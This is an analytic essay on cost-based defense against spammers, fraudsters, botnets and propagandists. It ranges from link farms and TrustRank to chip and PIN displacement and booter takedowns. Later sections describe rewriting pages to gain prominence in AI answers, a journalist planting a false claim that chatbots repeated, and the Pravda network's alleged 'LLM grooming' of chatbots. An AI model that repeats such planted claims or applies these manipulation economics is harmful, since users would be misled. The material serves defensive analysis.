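A farm of 1,000 pages gives its target a score of about 460/N, at least 460 times the average. A farm of 2,000 pages gives it about 919/N. The score grows almost in proportion to the farm's size, so a spammer who doubles his spending on pages roughly doubles the target's score. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mention domain fees, hosting, hardware and time as limits on the size of a farm, but don't estimate what they cost. If each page costs 10 cents, $100 buys 1,000 pages. At 20 cents each, it buys 500 pages and about half the score.

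Spammers can also get more from their farms by cooperating. In a single farm, the target links back to its supporting pages, passing them some of its score. If two spammers remove those links and link their targets to each other instead, each target receives the score the other passes on. With 1,000 supporting pages each, both targets' scores rise from 460/N to 851/N without either spammer buying another page.

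A link from someone else's website can be worth much more to a spammer than a farm page. One link from a page with 100 times the average score and ten outgoing links raises the target's score as much as 67 extra farm pages would. A spammer might get such a link by posting on an unmoderated message board. If farm pages cost 10 cents each, he should be willing to pay up to $6.70 for it. Raising the price of domains or hosting may therefore push spammers towards hijacking other people's pages.

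### Making links from strangers worth less

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a way to make the size of a farm matter less. It relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. Human experts choose a small set of reputable sites, called seeds, and a computer spreads trust outwards from them:

1. Each seed starts with an equal share of trust, and every other site starts with none.
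2. Each site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to.
3. Trust weakens by a factor of 0.85 at every step, and the seeds receive a fresh supply.
4. The computer repeats the calculation until the order of the sites settles.

In ordinary PageRank, every farm page has a small score of its own because the imaginary reader sometimes jumps to it at random. In TrustRank, the reader jumps only to seeds, so a farm page without links from trusted sites has no trust to pass on. Adding a million such pages doesn't raise the target's trust, so the spammer has to get links from sites that already have some.

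The researchers tested the method on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed in August 2003. They examined 1,250 candidate seeds by hand and kept 178. They then divided the sites into 20 groups, from the highest PageRank to the lowest, and made 20 groups of the same sizes by TrustRank. In a hand-checked sample, almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. Those spam sites fell by an average of seven groups under TrustRank. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam.

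A search engine that used this score could lower a spammer's income by ranking his pages where fewer people would visit them. To recover his rank, he would have to spend more on trusted links. But the experiment used a web whose spammers had adapted to existing rankings, so it could not show how they would respond to a change. They could hijack trusted sites, or publish something useful to attract honest links and hide links to spam in it. One of the authors also judged the sites himself, although he had learned how by watching search-company experts.

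Ranking by trust can also disadvantage honest new sites. More than a third of the sites in the AltaVista data had no incoming links, so they received no trust unless they were seeds. These sites already ranked low under PageRank, but a new site could still be hard to distinguish from spam until a trusted site linked to it.

Another defense compares a page's ordinary PageRank with the score it would have if only known good sites received random visits. A large gap suggests that most of the page's rank comes from a link farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reported that this method identified 25,000 sites in the AltaVista data, about 95% of which were targets of very large farms. Even an imperfect detector can raise spammers' costs, because if they disguise a farm with a less regular structure, they need more pages to get the same score.

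### The botnet that ran on other people's websites

A spammer who hijacks websites can get domains, hosting and reputation without paying for them. *Juice*, by Wang, Savage and Voelker, studies GR, a search-spam botnet built from hacked websites. Its operator installed software on the sites to show different content to different visitors, which is called cloaking. The software gave Google's crawler, the program that reads pages for the search engine, text and images about popular search topics and links to other hacked sites. It sent people who arrived from Google to a scam. The site's owner usually saw the normal page and had no reason to suspect anything.

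The software made the text by rearranging extracts from search results, so the operator didn't have to write it. The owner of one infected site gave the researchers a copy of the software, and they used it to identify other sites in the network, which they followed from October 2011 to June 2012.

The researchers found that GR had an average of 695 active sites at a time and only 1,497 different ones over the nine months. Email botnets often had tens or hundreds of thousands of machines, and Storm gained and lost thousands a day. When the researchers later intercepted requests from GR's sites, they estimated that the network had 2,365 of them, which was still small compared with email botnets.

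Wang and his co-authors took the botnet's small size and low turnover as signs that defenders were putting little pressure on it. Other evidence supports this reading. The software could use backup domains if its main server disappeared, but when the researchers checked some of the domains for the coming year, the operator had registered none of them. A month after one update, a third of the sites were still running outdated software. The network also kept sending links to almost all the sites that owners had cleaned, a waste the operator could apparently tolerate, since those links no longer helped him.

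The contrast with Storm may be partly because Storm ran largely on personal computers, which people switch off, while websites normally stay online all day. But the hacked sites also stayed infected for a long time. More than half of those that owners eventually cleaned had been infected for over two months. The researchers contacted nearly 70 owners, and only seven removed the software.

Google acted faster than the owners, but the operator still had time to make money. During a surge in April 2011, the researchers repeated searches that had led to GR's sites. The number of spam results rose from 374 to 1,089 within 24 hours, and Google took more than 48 hours to begin countering them with warnings. At its peak, GR supplied 58% of the cloaked results the researchers found for popular searches.

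Google's warnings and the operator's own changes kept most of these sites from earning for long. Between April and September 2011, 2,128 hacked sites sent searchers to scams, and 56% did so for less than a week. That was long enough to make a profit if a site cost almost nothing to hijack. For example, if breaking into a site costs $5 and it earns $10 a day, the spammer recovers his money in half a day. Removing the site from search results after one day instead of two halves his income but still leaves him a profit.

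### What happened when a scam stopped paying

GR's main source of income in early 2011 was fake antivirus software, which frightened people into paying to remove viruses they didn't have. That summer, an FBI operation and problems with card payments disrupted the trade. GR's activity in popular searches fell sharply at about the same time, and by July few of its sites were still sending visitors to scams.

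The operator tried to make money in other ways, sending visitors to pirated films, sites that installed malware, and advertisers who paid for clicks. In October he turned to counterfeit software, but by December the network had stopped redirecting visitors. Wang and his co-authors concluded that attacking the scam's income had worked much better than cleaning the websites or labelling the search results.

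The timing supports the view that losing fake antivirus income contributed to GR's decline, although it can't show that this caused the whole decline. The fall in July is better evidence than the later results, which understate GR's activity because from September it also targeted searches for cheap software, which the researchers' crawler didn't track. The operator still had hundreds of hacked websites after the decline, but without a scam that paid well he had less reason to use them.

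### Sixteen markets for counterfeit goods

Search + Seizure examined defenses against sellers of counterfeit luxury goods from November 2013 to July 2014. Each day, the researchers searched Google for 100 terms in each of 16 markets. Most markets were single brands, such as Louis Vuitton or Nike, and a few were categories, such as watches. They found 2.77 million spam results that led through about 27,000 websites to 7,484 shops.

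The researchers used similarities in the pages' code to trace 58% of the results to 52 campaigns. The campaigns competed for the same searches, and the larger ones advertised many brands. In the five worst-affected markets, spam at times made up 31% to 42% of the first 100 results. To see whether a defense reduced sales, they created 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and compared the order numbers from week to week.

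Losing its search rankings seemed to hurt a campaign called KEY. In December 2013 its pages largely disappeared from the results, and new orders slowed soon afterwards. Its shops later stopped processing orders altogether. The fall in orders shows the value of ranking well, but the researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages or KEY's operators had stopped promoting them.

Another campaign, MOONKIS, kept selling without a good rank in the searches the researchers followed. For most of March 2014, it had almost no pages in the top ten results but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders remained steady. Customers may have looked past the first page or used other search terms. The researchers found fewer than half of the websites that sent visitors to the Chanel shop, so they could easily have missed some of MOONKIS's traffic too. So pushing pages out of the top ten for a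 few known searches may not reduce sales much.

Google's warning labels were too rare and too slow to have much effect. Google marked only 2.5% of the spam results with "This site may be hacked", and people could still click through. The label usually appeared only on a site's home page, while the spam was often on other pages. Labelling every spam page on the affected sites would have covered about 50% more results. For sites that the researchers saw before Google labelled them, the label took an average of 13 to 32 days to appear. The average is a range because the exact date Google added each label was uncertain.

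### Why seizing shops cost so little

Brand owners could ask a court to give them a shop's domain. Two organizations, Greer, Burns & Crain and SMGPA, had obtained almost 40,000 domains for brands in just over two years. The researchers observed what happened to 290 of the shops in their data.

| | Greer, Burns & Crain | SMGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Shops seized | 214 | 76 |
| Average time in search results before seizure | 58 to 68 days | 48 to 56 days |
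| Shops the campaigns replaced | 130 | 57 |
| Average time until replacement | Within 7 days | Within 15 days |

Seized shops were easy to replace because customers usually reached them through hacked websites. When a brand seized a shop, the shop's operators could send visitors from the same websites to a new domain. They kept their search ranking and had to replace only the domain, the cheapest part of the operation.

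If a shop lasts 63 days before it is seized and its replacement takes seven, its operators lose 10% of their selling time. If the shop lasts 52 days and the replacement takes 15, they lose 22%. These figures assume that the shop sells nothing during the gap and that its income is otherwise steady. They exclude the 103 shops without an observed replacement, whose operators may have given up or moved elsewhere.

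A loss of 10% or more would matter if every shop faced it, but the seizures covered only 3.9% of the shops in the study. Brands also tended to collect hundreds or thousands of domains before going to court, which spread the legal costs but gave each shop more time to earn. Wang and colleagues estimated that seizing a domain could cost 50 to 100 times as much as buying a new one.

Some operators recovered even faster than average. When a brand seized a British Abercrombie shop in February 2014, the shop's orders fell immediately, but the campaign began sending visitors to another domain within 24 hours. The operators of the Chanel shop had already moved their visitors to a second domain when the first was seized on 11 July. They may have expected the seizure, although the researchers could not confirm this.

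Customs seizures did not add much to costs either. One supplier's shipping records covered about 279,000 orders over nine months. Authorities stopped roughly 19,000 parcels in China or at their destination, while 256,000 arrived. Replacing the lost goods at $20 each would add about $1.50 to the cost of each successful delivery.

The operators were more vulnerable where they had fewer replacements. The researchers' successful purchases went through only three banks, so payments were a possible chokepoint, as they had been for pharmacy spam. The hacked websites were also harder to replace than the shop domains, but acting against them could harm their innocent owners. A search engine can remove a hacked page from its results without taking the owner's domain, so fast demotion harms owners less than seizure does.

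### Google's attempts to frustrate spammers

Google has sometimes described its aim in terms similar to those of cost-based defense. In a 2013 interview, Matt Cutts, then head of its web-spam team, said the most straightforward way to stop spammers was to deny them money. He said Google also wanted to "break their spirits" and designed some of its algorithms to frustrate them.

A patent Google received in 2012 describes a way to make it harder for spammers to learn what works. When someone changes a page to improve its rank, the search engine can delay the improvement or temporarily move the page in the wrong direction. Spammers then can't easily tell whether the change worked, and they may undo a useful trick or reveal themselves by making more changes. They would have to work for the information that, as Plice and his co-authors complained, email filters gave them freely. The patent doesn't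 show whether Google ever used the method, which would also confuse honest website owners.

In March 2024 Google announced rules against three cheap ways to rank:

- **Mass-produced pages.** A spammer publishes large numbers of unhelpful pages to catch many different searches. The rule applies whether people or software wrote them, so he can't avoid it by changing how he produces the text.
- **Expired domains.** A spammer buys a domain that its former owner has given up and uses its old reputation to promote unrelated content. One of Google's examples was gambling content on a former primary school's site.
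- **Rented reputation.** A company places its pages on an established website, such as a newspaper's, to benefit from that site's rank. Google began enforcing this rule in May 2024.

Each rule reduces the value of something a spammer could otherwise buy for less than the cost of building a reputation. Suppose he pays $500 for an expired domain that earns $20 a day, so he needs 25 days to recover his money. If Google cancels the domain's inherited rank after ten days, he loses $300. If Google demotes only the page it has noticed, he can put another on the same domain and keep earning. Losing the domain's reputation costs him more because he has to buy or build another.

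The rented-reputation rule also affects the website that rents out the space. A newspaper may refuse a spammer or charge him more if accepting his pages could reduce its search traffic. But an honest newspaper may earn money from shopping guides or discount codes produced with another company. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting publishers' commercial content under this policy.

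### What the measurements leave out

Google expected its March 2024 changes, together with earlier efforts, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. It later put the reduction at 45%. These are Google's own figures, and they combine the effects of the ranking changes and the new rules. They don't measure whether the remaining spammers earned less, since a ranking change could remove many pages nobody visited and leave the most profitable ones in place.

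Google rolled out another spam update between 26 August and 22 September 2025 but did not publish an estimate of how much spam it removed. Website owners often measure such updates by comparing their search traffic before and after. A fall in one spammer's traffic may mean that Google has made spam less profitable, or that another spammer has taken his place. A better test would track a fixed group of spam campaigns, including any replacement sites, and record their spending, their income and how many days they ranked.

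*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) followed 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to have lower-quality text, more signs of search optimization, and more affiliate links, which pay the website a commission on sales. Search-engine updates helped, but often only for a while. These results are consistent with the idea that a temporary loss of rank doesn't drive everyone out of a profitable market, although affiliate links don't prove that a page is spam, and the study came before Google's 2024 rules took effect.

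### Buying a place in an AI answer

Search engines and chatbots that write answers from web pages give spammers another way to make money. A company can benefit if the answer recommends its product, even when the reader never visits its website. The company may also need fewer links if the system uses pages that rank below the top result.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *GEO*, tested ways of rewriting web pages to make them more prominent in AI-generated answers. Adding quotations, statistics or references increased visibility by up to about 40% in their main tests. Repeating keywords, an old search spam trick, did little. In one comparison, adding references more than doubled the visibility of pages that had ranked fifth, while pages that had ranked first lost some visibility. Editing text may therefore replace some of the links a search spammer would otherwise have to buy. But the researchers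 measured pages' space and prominence in the answers, not sales, and useful references can also improve a page for readers.

A small demonstration suggests that search manipulation can be very cheap to set up when there is no competing information. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes on a false article for his own website, naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. If his time was worth $30 an hour, the manipulation cost $10.

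Few people would ask that question, though, so the rank had almost no commercial value. A spammer who wants an AI system to recommend his credit card or hotel has to compete with other spammers and many established pages. He may still save money on links, but his costs will rise if the system gives more weight to trusted sources or checks claims against several independent ones. Independent sources help only if he can't cheaply create them himself, so ten new websites that repeat the same invented review should count for little more than one.

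## Displacement, recovery and attackers who do not seek profit

When a defense makes an attack unprofitable, the attacker may stop, or he may find another use for the same skills, which criminologists call displacement. Spam merchants who lost one bank looked for another, and the operator of the GR botnet turned to pirated films when fake antivirus software stopped paying.

Suppose an attacker earns $100 a day from one kind of fraud, could earn $70 from another, and could earn $50 at an honest job. A defense that costs him $20 a day won't make him switch, but one that costs him $40 will move him to the second fraud, and his income will fall to $70. An attacker who already knew his options loses money by switching, or he would have switched earlier. But the harm to victims can rise even as his income falls. If the first fraud costs its victims $1 for each dollar he earns and the second costs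 them $3, the switch raises the harm from $100 a day to $210.

| What changes | Example | The defender gains if | Society gains if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A thief gives up on one bank's customers and tries another bank's | The thief leaves | The new victims lose less than the old ones did |
| Method | A thief who can't copy a card tricks its owner into revealing a passcode | The new method takes less from the defender | The new method does less harm in total |
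| Channel | A thief uses stolen card details online instead of in shops | The defender's own losses fall | Losses in the two channels together fall |

In each case the gain also has to exceed the cost of the defense.

### Chip cards and online fraud

In 2004 Britain introduced chip and PIN, which replaced the magnetic stripe and signature in shops with a chip and a secret number. The chip is much harder to copy than the stripe, which thieves can copy easily. The table gives losses on British cards. Its figures come from Electronic Payments International up to 2008, PYMNTS for 2010, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* for later years.

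| Year | Counterfeit cards | Online, phone and mail-order fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m |
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* reports that losses from online, phone and mail-order fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005. APACS, the British payments association, believed that chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online. But total card fraud losses fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million over the same period, so other card fraud fell by £53.6 million while remote fraud rose by £20.4 million. Even if displacement caused the whole rise, fraudsters recovered less than 40% of what they had lost elsewhere.

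Criminals also copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries whose shops and cash machines did not yet read chips. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reported that fraud abroad had nearly doubled in two years. This is why counterfeit losses were higher in 2008 than before chip and PIN, even though losses at British retailers fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International's *A concerted effort to lower payments fraud in the UK*. As other countries adopted chips, criminals had fewer places to use the copies, and counterfeit losses are now 97% below their peak.

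Online fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, but online shopping was growing too, so some of the increase would have happened without chip cards. Losses then fell by almost a third in two years, while chip cards remained in use. Card fraud as a whole fell from about 14p per £100 spent in 2004 to 12p in 2008 and less than 6p in 2025. Many other defenses contributed to the decline, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that fraudsters simply move all their fraud elsewhere.

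American figures also suggest that displacement was limited. The Federal Reserve (2018) reported that counterfeit fraud fell from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016, as the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. Over the same period, remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. This rise was three times the fall in counterfeit fraud, so displacement from counterfeiting can explain at most a third of it. Fraud had also been growing before chips were common. According to the full study, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, the number of fraudulent credit card payments more than doubled between 2012 and 2015.

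Banks could gain from fraud moving online even if total losses stayed the same. The blog post *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* pointed out that losses in shops tend to fall on banks, while online losses are spread over many merchants. The post suggested that this might explain why the industry spent £1 billion to £2 billion on chip and PIN but comparatively little on online fraud.

### Smaller thefts and persuaded victims

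British banks later made online fraud harder by sending customers one-time passcodes to confirm purchases. Criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing the codes. UK Finance counted 3.2 million cases of remote card fraud in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2016, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Criminals needed over twice as many frauds to steal roughly the same amount. If each fraud takes as much work as before, they earn less than half as much for their time. But more than twice as many cards now have to be reported and replaced.

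Other criminals persuade victims to send the money themselves. Losses from these scams reached £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% in a year. Banks have had some success against scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, partly by checking whether the name on an account matches the one the customer typed. These fell from over half of the losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Name checks don't help with investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams, because the victim is paying the person they intend to pay. Losses from those scams rose over the same period, to £437 million.

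The increase in this second group since 2020 is about £156 million larger than the decrease in the first, so displacement between them can't be the whole explanation. Some of the losses UK Finance recorded in 2025 also came from scams that began years earlier. The total for all types of payment fraud is a better measure of the overall effect, because it still includes fraudsters who move from one type to another. That total rose only 6% between 2020 and 2025, from £1.20 billion to £1.28 billion, without adjusting for inflation.

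### How often crime moves

Criminologists have looked for displacement after many kinds of crime prevention, such as better locks, lighting and surveillance. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations containing 574 observations of whether crime had moved. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite, a "diffusion of benefit", in 27%. In those cases, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure did not protect, possibly because offenders don't know exactly how far the protection extends. When crime did move, the amount displaced tended to be smaller than the reduction.

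These percentages come from two reviewers who recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. A large shift and a small one count equally, so the 26% figure is not the share of prevented crimes that happen elsewhere. The Center recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies covering larger areas, also concluded that displacement was uncommon.

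The evidence on displacement mostly concerns crime in physical places, and moving to a new target is usually easier online. A burglar who leaves his neighbourhood has to travel and learn new streets, while someone with a list of stolen card numbers can try another website in seconds. Researchers can also miss displacement if they look in the wrong place. A study that counted only fraud in British shops would have missed both the online fraud and the counterfeit cards abroad.

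### The shutdown of Rustock

A defense can also lose its effect as attackers replace what they lost. In March 2011 Microsoft and American law-enforcement officials shut down Rustock, a botnet that had been sending up to 13.8 billion spam emails a day. Symantec measured a 33.6% fall in global spam between 15 and 17 March (*MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%*, 2011). Other measurements differ because they use other periods or sources. Nisbet (2011), an analyst at Symantec, reported a 12% fall between 16 and 17 March, while ITPro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* cited a 40.4% fall from the week before and an IBM estimate of 35% to 40%.

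Silicon UK reported that daily spam fell from 52 billion messages to 33 billion within a week, but the total for March was only about 2% lower. A fall of a third in the middle of the month should have reduced the total by about a sixth if nothing else had changed. But other botnets increased their output, and Bagle became the most active.

However, Dark Reading's *Rustock Botnet* (2012), a press release from the German email-security company eleven, reported that spam was still 61.2% lower in February 2012 than in February 2011. One company's mail may not represent the world's, and the shutdown may not explain the whole decline. Rustock mainly advertised medicines, and in the same year pharmacy programs were losing their bank accounts because of brand owners' complaints. With fewer ways to collect money, spammers had less reason to replace the botnet.

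Rustock's owners also had fewer infected machines to return to. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reports Microsoft's estimate that the number fell from over 1.6 million at the end of March to just over 700,000 in June. The drop matters because shutting down a botnet's servers leaves its malware on people's computers. Rustock had already stopped sending spam for several days over the previous Christmas and then returned at full strength.

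### Attacks for hire

Researchers have measured recovery more closely in the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Customers use them to disconnect opponents from online games, and some teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks by using machines that imitate the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. It then compared the weekly counts with the numbers expected from the trend and the season. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods and three further sources of data to study two later waves of seizures. The table's last column multiplies the reduction by its length to show how many weeks'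 worth of normal attacks each action may have prevented.

| Action | Reduction | Length | Weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
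| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20% to 40% | At most about 6 weeks | At most 2.4 |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear effect | None | None |

The December results may be too favourable, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues therefore treated their first result as an upper bound.

Some booters had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes one whose operator had registered a spare domain in June 2018. Three days after the FBI took the old domain that December, the new one was among the million most visited websites. Of the 48 booters that police seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police seized the following May came back.

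But the returning booters had lost most of their customers. Their new domains got 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most of the names were nearly the same. The number of attacks still recovered, so customers had probably found other booters or other ways to attack. The two services that reported over half of all attacks had survived both waves. A defender who looked only at the seized sites would have greatly overestimated how much the seizures helped victims.

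A temporary reduction in attacks can still be worthwhile if the operation costs less than the damage it prevents. If each operation reduced attacks for six to ten weeks, keeping them down all year would take five to nine operations. The failure of the second wave suggests that repeated seizures may achieve less, since the operators who had stayed in the market after the first wave were presumably more committed or better prepared.

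Reducing demand may be cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but the effect disappeared soon after they ended. Making payment harder also helped. When PayPal closed the accounts of a large booter called vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin, as Collier and colleagues noted.

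### Grudges, causes and single victims

Booter operators want money, but most of their customers don't expect to earn any. Someone who pays $20 to knock a rival offline wants revenge or amusement. He has no break-even conversion rate, so a defense can't stop him by making the attack unprofitable. He can still decide that it isn't worth the money, trouble or risk, especially if he is a teenager who must learn to use Bitcoin and worry about a visit from the police.

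Raising such an attacker's costs can also give him a reason to retaliate. After the seizure of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, which Collier and colleagues attributed to reprisals against the Dutch police who had led the operation. The Netherlands normally received only 2% or 3% of all attacks, so the reprisals were small compared with the worldwide fall. The attackers had nothing to gain financially, but they still stopped after about four weeks.

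People who attack for a cause also get tired. Vu and colleagues mention that volunteer hackers who joined in recent armed conflicts lost interest. By contrast, an online forum devoted to hate and harassment recovered within a few months after several technology companies tried to shut it down in late 2022. A forum gives its members company as well as a cause, which may make them more willing to put up with inconvenience.

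An attacker with one chosen victim has fewer alternatives. Someone who wants to read a former partner's email won't switch to a stranger's if the partner's account is better protected. He may try another method, such as stealing the partner's phone, but if the protection stops him, nobody else suffers instead.

### The Pravda network

Governments can pay for attacks that never earn anything. The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish large amounts of pro-Kremlin material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network has 150 sites, which produce no original content and copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cited an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site. Even at a cent per visitor, that site would earn less than $10 a day, and the network has no evident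 source of income.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network was writing for chatbots instead of people. If its pages enter a chatbot's training data or search results, the chatbot may repeat their claims to a much larger audience. The group called this "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots run on. Its researchers later wrote in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that NewsGuard and the Digital Forensic Research Lab had confirmed that some major chatbots cited the network. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread.

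*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of grooming. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites. The researchers suggested that such references can come from "data voids", subjects with little reliable information. They described their analysis as small-scale.

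Both tests' results can be correct. Ridl pointed out that the academics published a detailed method, while NewsGuard did not fully disclose its own. It also noted that chatbots in the academic study used pro-Kremlin sites more often for questions with little coverage elsewhere. A test built from false stories that few others have covered will therefore find more repetition than one about widely reported events. Lawfare also described data voids as a way for propaganda to reach chatbots, but attributed some of the failures to deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots. Neither test can show what the network's operators intended or whether readers believed the answers.

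Defenders can still do something about data voids. If journalists publish a reliable account of a false story, or a chatbot gives little weight to sites that only copy others, each additional Pravda page has less effect. The operators might respond by publishing more pages, since copying is cheap, or by moving the money into television, paid influencers or something else that works better. That shift would be displacement by method, and it would benefit the chatbot's users without necessarily reducing propaganda.

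### Which premises fail

Each case affects the four premises of cost-based defense differently.

| Attacker | Seeks profit | Has a limited budget | Has alternatives | Losses are tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraudster | Yes | Yes | Yes, including other frauds | Usually, when the bank refunds them |
| Rustock's owners and booter operators | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a new botnet or website | Usually |
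| Booter customer | No | Yes, often a small one | Yes, unless only one victim will do | Usually, as most attacks are short |
| Person pursuing a former partner | No | Yes, though he may have plenty of time | Other methods, but no other victims | Often not |
| Volunteer hacker with a cause | No | Yes, mainly time and enthusiasm | Yes | Depends on the target |
| State behind a propaganda network | No | Yes, but a large one | Yes, including other propaganda | Unclear |

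The profit premise fails for the last four attackers, but all of them have limited budgets. Suppose an attacker has a budget B, each attempt costs him c, and each has an independent probability p of success. He can make B / c attempts, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c)

An attacker who has $1,000 and pays $10 per attempt, with a 1% chance of success each time, can make 100 attempts and has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender raises the cost to $40, he can afford only 25 attempts, and his chance falls to 22%. The higher cost protects his victim even though he never expected to make money. He may also decide that a 22% chance isn't worth $1,000 and spend the money on something else.

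A state with $1 million could make 25,000 attempts at $40 each and would almost certainly succeed. To reduce its chance to 22% as well, the defender would have to raise the cost to $40,000 per attempt or cut the chance of success per attempt to about one in 100,000. An attacker with no budget limit can keep trying at any cost per attempt until he succeeds, unless the defender makes success impossible or catches him first.

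## How language models change the attacker's costs

A defense that works by raising an attacker's costs weakens when something else lowers them. The attacker with $1,000 in the earlier example had a 22% chance of success when each attempt cost him $40. If a language model cuts that cost to $1, he can try 1,000 times and will almost certainly succeed. How much a real attacker saves depends on what he was spending the money on.

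### What gets cheaper and what does not

| What the attacker needs | Without a language model | With one |
|---|---|---|
| One text for millions of people | Almost free per message | Hardly any saving |
| A message tailored to one person | About half an hour of work | A few cents or less |
| Translation | A translator or a fluent accomplice | Almost free |
| Conversation with people who reply | Work on every reply | Potentially cents |
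| Accounts, phone numbers and domains | From under a cent to several dollars each | Little change |
| Delivery | Filters, blacklists and sending limits | Filters that look for repeated text catch less, but the other obstacles remain |
| Getting paid | A merchant account, money mules or a launderer | Little change |

In the profit equation, cheap tailoring lowers c for attackers who used to write to each victim by hand. Bulk senders can use it to raise r, their conversion rate, but it is expensive for them. Even at $0.002 a message, the lowest estimate in the studies below, a million tailored messages cost $2,000. Storm's pharmacy spam earned about $4 per million messages, so tailoring would have needed to multiply its sales by about 500 to pay for itself.

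Language models therefore most change the attacks that fall between mass spam and fraud tailored by hand to each victim. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and studying a few closely, and that language models could let them do both.

### Why an implausible story saves work

Many scam emails mention Nigeria, although people now associate the country with this kind of fraud. On a website that catalogues such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and 34% named another West African country. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) asks why people who lie about everything else don't lie about the country too.

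His answer was that the first email costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up the scammer's time. Most people who reply to a believable story later become suspicious and never pay. An absurd story drives them off at the start, leaving the scammer with the few who are most likely to send money.

Let C be the cost of dealing with one person who replies, and G the net gain from one who pays. Answering everyone is profitable only if:

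share of repliers who pay > C / (G + C)

If 1% of them pay, G must be more than 99 times C. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two emails, assuming each victim pays $500.

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 20 | 15 |
| Profit at $20 per conversation | −$10,000 | $5,500 |
| Profit at 10 cents per conversation | $9,900 | $7,490 |

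To break even at $20 per conversation, the scammer needs at least 4% of the people who reply to pay him. Only 2% of those who answer the believable email pay, compared with 15% of those who answer the absurd one. With the absurd email, he gets five fewer victims but has 900 fewer conversations. Herley's explanation fits the emails, though some scammers may just copy texts that have worked for others.

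### When conversation costs almost nothing

If a chatbot can hold each conversation for 10 cents, the believable email earns more. In this example, that is true at any cost below about $2.78 per conversation. Scammers then have no reason to put off sceptical people, and the public loses implausibility as a warning sign.

Cheaper attempts also change whom an attacker approaches. Herley considered an attacker who picks targets by visible signs that are informative but imperfect. If one person in 100 is a profitable victim, and a success earns nine times the cost of an attempt, the attacker does best by approaching 34% of the profitable victims and 1.3% of everyone else. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the same calculation gives about 80% of the profitable victims, more than twice as many as before, and 17% of everyone else, 13 times as many.

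Cheaper attempts also help scammers with small budgets. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20. A scammer with $10,000 can make 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds a victim. If each attempt costs 10 cents, he can make 100,000 attempts and expect about 100 victims. He also learns what profitable victims look like, which Herley had thought would be too expensive for most attackers.

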